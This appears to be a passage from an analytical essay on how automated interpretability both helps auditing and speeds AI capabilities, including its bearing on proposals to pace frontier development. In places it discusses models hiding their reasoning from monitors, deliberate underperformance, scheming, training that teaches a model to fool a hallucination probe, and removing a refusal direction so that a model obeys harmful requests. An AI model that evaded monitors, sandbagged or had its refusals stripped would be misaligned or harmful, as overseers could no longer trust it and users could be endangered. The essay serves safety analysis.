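A readout that helps an auditor find a fault also helps a developer fix it, and a model with fewer faults is usually a better product. If AI systems both found and fixed the faults, interpretability would become part of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Tan and colleagues present their benchmark in these terms, calling monitoring and auditing a missing pillar of autonomous AI development and testing whether agents can do this work. Better auditing would make such development safer, but it would also remove one of the reasons to keep people involved.

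### Why safety may depend on automation

Spending one minute on each of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would take one person about 280 years of full-time work. That dictionary covers one layer of a model that Anthropic has long since replaced. Analysis can keep pace with new models only if AI systems do most of it.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) adds a more urgent reason, which is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people who read only a model's output will catch fewer problems. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from seeking mainly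 a full account of how networks work to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also investigates incidents, often mainly to find out what led a model to act as it did, which the transcript may not show.

These are good reasons to want such tools, but their record is mixed. They helped auditors with some implanted flaws but did not help Claude predict how ordinary behaviour would change. Monitoring is the use with the best evidence, but simple probes, like Google's for Gemini, can also do it without requiring a model to describe itself.

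### When the research could be automated

A 2025 forecast predicted, with 66% confidence, that AI would automate open-ended interpretability research, including developing new paradigms, between 2027 and 2030. It assumed that this research needs AI that can complete tasks taking between 40 and 1,000 hours, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days. Starting from one-hour tasks, AI would need 5.3 doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take about a year and a half at the fastest rate. Reaching 1,000 hours would take ten doublings, or nearly seven years at the slowest rate.

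The forecast also assumed that researchers can score interpretability methods automatically. One agent would develop a method on some practice tasks. A second agent would then use the method on tasks the first had never seen, and the reward would depend on how much the method improved the second agent's results and reduced the computation it needed. The tasks would have answers that are hard to work out but easy to check, and about 25 of them might be enough.

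One suggested task is to predict which training examples would improve a model most. An agent that learned to do this would be a better interpretability researcher by the proposed measure, but it could also use this skill to train stronger models.

Even if the plan worked, the results might not be what auditors need. The forecast gave a 5% chance of fully translating a network into understandable parts, and a 15% chance that methods that ignore the internals would perform best on every task. The most likely outcome, at 35%, was a partial decomposition. That might help distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure, but it could miss a model scheming towards a long-term goal if all the practice tasks were short.

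Progress in 2026 has outpaced part of this forecast. Claude agents have beaten experienced researchers' best ideas within hours on alignment problems with a clear score. Agents are further behind on open-ended interpretability. In September, the agents that Tan and colleagues tested still trailed human experts at choosing a single feature, a far narrower job than inventing a new paradigm. But the agents' benchmark scores rose with a broad index of AI capability, with a rank correlation of 0.80. That suggests agents will improve at this work as models get better, even if nobody trains them for it. The early end of the forecast range is still possible, though there is no evidence so far that agents can choose good research questions and judge the answers without people.

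### Barez's plan to link explanation to correction

Activation oracles and similar tools read information from a model without changing it. In the January 2026 research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez argues that explanations should lead to corrections. The agenda's eight research questions together describe a system for people who know their own subject but not how AI works.

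In the main example, a doctor asks why a model suggested a diagnosis. The system reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group where the usual link doesn't hold, and asks for a correction. An AI agent then takes five steps:

1. It turns the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals.
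2. It looks for the features or circuits behind the mistake.
3. It tries several editing methods and predicts their side effects.
4. It makes the least harmful edit permanent.
5. It checks the result, including whether the model still considers iron deficiency where it should, and reports back to the doctor.

This gives interpretability a practical standard that reconstruction scores lack. An explanation is good if it helps an expert notice a mistake, and the agent has found the right part of the model if editing it fixes the problem. But the agenda is a proposal without results. Barez cites earlier methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, that change individual facts in a model's weights, but predicting everything else an edit will change is harder.

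The plan would also make models more capable. Barez expects them to build up expert knowledge that was never in their training data, with each correction helping all similar patients. Experts' mistakes would spread in the same way. In another of Barez's examples, a model suggests a lung infection for a patient with a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, and offers to steer it to give them more. But those symptoms after a long flight can also mean a blood clot in the lung, so an edit that made the model more likely to suggest jet lag could be dangerous. The agent's checks would catch this only if they included a patient with a clot.

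### Diagnosing faults in training

The clearest documented case of a copy of a model helping to diagnose a problem in the model's training involved malformed data that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in other languages. Removing such data would make the model more useful to customers, whether or not the fault posed a safety risk. But it would restore an ability the model should already have had, which is a smaller gain than adding a new one.

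Goodfire hopes that similar tools will trace many kinds of bad behaviour to their causes. Its example is a ChatGPT version that flattered users too much. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, and better tools might have helped them find out what. This is a guess, and we can't infer from it how often such a diagnosis would succeed.

### Using features as training signals

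Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes using interpretability during training. Ordinary training teaches a model everything that an example contains. If a model trains on texts in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate, it gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE feature f:

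score = average over tokens of z_f (d_f · g)

Here g is the gradient, which describes how the training loss would change if the activation changed. A feature scores highly if it is active and its direction aligns with the gradient. Suppose that at some token the pirate feature has an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 with the gradient, while the maths feature has an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.2. The pirate feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the maths feature contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so at that token the example is more relevant to pirate talk than to maths.

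A developer could then try to keep the maths and discard the rest. Removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns to represent pirate talk another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem. The company imagines a language model reviewing every training example and using written principles to decide what the trained model should learn from it.

Goodfire's most developed case is a method for reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A probe that detects hallucinations supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so training can't change how that copy represents a given text. According to Goodfire, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

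This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't remove the danger of training a model to produce harmless readouts. The trained model can still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy fails to recognise. To rule that out, researchers need to check the remaining hallucinations without using the probe.

Goodfire also considers what happens to auditing if developers use interpretability in training. It suggests using tools that take little compute, such as SAEs, for training, and slower ones, such as activation oracles and interpretability agents, for a thorough test before release. It concedes that the two sets of tools may not be fully independent. The final test could also be weak, since activation oracles still miss most hidden words. Much of Goodfire's optimism depends on how good it expects agents to become.

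In the essay, Goodfire expects the same technique to give closer control over what a model learns to value and faster learning from less data. Faster learning is a gain in capability, and Goodfire expects a "dramatically better return to scale". It says its methods have so far mostly shaped fairly simple behaviours.

Goodfire says it isn't trying to create superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, and that its main goal is to learn from specialised scientific models. But other companies could use the same methods for other purposes. Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the methods' success. It announced this line of research along with a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast episode with two Goodfire leaders.

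### Editing behaviour and guiding architecture

A feature that detects harmful intent can help a monitor recognise dangerous requests, but it may also let someone change which requests the model refuses. Researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction to study introspection, and others could make the same kind of edit to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The risk is greatest for models with public weights, since outsiders can't normally edit the activations of a closed model.

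AI agents have begun to find edits too. Goodfire's 2025 account of research agents describes a test run in which an agent called Scribe analysed a vision model. Scribe identified a direction that researchers could use to remove some of the model's weights and reduce unwanted memorisation. This is a step from analysing a model to changing it, although Scribe was not studying itself.

Using self-analysis to improve architectures takes more steps. AlphaEvolve and Claude designed new probes and SAEs, which read a model without changing it. Human researchers have used interpretability more directly to improve architectures. To design H3, a 2022 alternative to the transformer, researchers tested existing designs on tasks from research into induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier pattern and continue it. They then built a layer that could do what those designs couldn't. An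 AI system could do the same with its own circuits, but it could understand how a network does something without knowing what would do it better.

None of these cases measures how much sooner a developer reached a given level of ability than it would have by ordinary means, such as searching the training data or running more experiments. The dual-use argument depends on that measurement.

### Whether to publish

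In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives a common argument for publishing safety research (Amodei, 2026). He writes that other companies can adopt a safety technique once it is public, so one careful company can make the whole industry safer. Another argument is that publishing a tool lets outsiders look for its flaws. Because Anthropic released trained NLAs, outsiders could test them for private codes and count their unsupported claims. Companies that relied on a secret tool might have taken much longer to learn about these problems.

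The arguments against publishing also start from the fact that other companies can adopt what they read. If a technique reduces the amount of data a model needs, publishing it helps every competitor, including those that spend nothing on safety. Detailed descriptions of an audit also make it easier for a developer to train models that pass it, and the descriptions may end up in the models' training data. Claude was already able to list the attention heads in a well-known circuit from memory, and a later model could remember how auditors look for hidden aims.

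The balance therefore depends on what researchers publish. Error rates and failed replications help auditors a great deal and do little to make models more capable, while an algorithm that learns more from each example mainly makes models more capable. Goodfire expects to release much of its work and argues that a wider range of tools will make it easier to keep training and testing separate. That argument supports releasing tests more than it supports releasing training methods.

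### The dispute over pacing

In July 2026 this question became part of a larger argument about AI systems that do AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* explains that they asked for an international effort because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so each needs a way to verify that the others are slowing down too.

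In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The November essay proposed a rule that companies wait after training a much more capable model, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait on its own.

Critics consider this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six model generations would add only 84 days, and argues that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

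Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because companies can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate models would be.

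### Where interpretability falls

Anthropic's rule depends on the aim of the research. During the 14 days, Anthropic won't use the new model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The rule would presumably allow an investigation into why the model deceives people, even if the investigation found a fault in the training data and correcting it made the next model better.

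Other proposals classify research by its effects. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies disclose how they use their computing power and then shift it away from capabilities research. They count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Read strictly, this definition would include a lot of interpretability research. They accept that the boundary is unclear and mainly want to avoid exempting work with large effects on capabilities.

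The computing power available for interpretability could depend heavily on whether it is classified as capabilities research or other research. In one illustration of the plan from Larsen and Dean (2026), capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while other research rises from 4% to 11%.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes exempting "narrow safety activities", but prefers restricting some harmless work to exempting work that speeds up AI. It also treats work that needs little computing power as negligible. That makes sense for most research but may not suit interpretability. Training an NLA for an open model like Gemma takes little computing power by a large AI company's standards, so a limit on computing power would barely restrict it, even though a single finding from such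 a tool could change how the company trains its next model.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a different rule, which would allow only safety testing of a new model for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The period would begin once the company had given an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. This rule separates studying a new model from using it as a researcher. Self-interpretation blurs that distinction, because an NLA for the new model starts as a copy of it. Training that copy to describe the model's activations looks like testing, but asking the new model to design better SAEs looks like research, even if the company wants the SAEs for safety.

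Disclosure would help only if companies reported their findings as well as their use of computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. A company could report all three without revealing that an interpretability result had changed its training.

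One possible rule would let a new model and its copies analyse that model during the wait, and let the company use the results to repair it or block its release. The company would log each finding with the auditor and not use it to train more capable successors until the wait ended. This would delay some safety fixes for the next model, so the auditor would need the power to make exceptions. But the analysis could start at once, and some of it, such as training an NLA, may be fast enough to finish within even a short wait.
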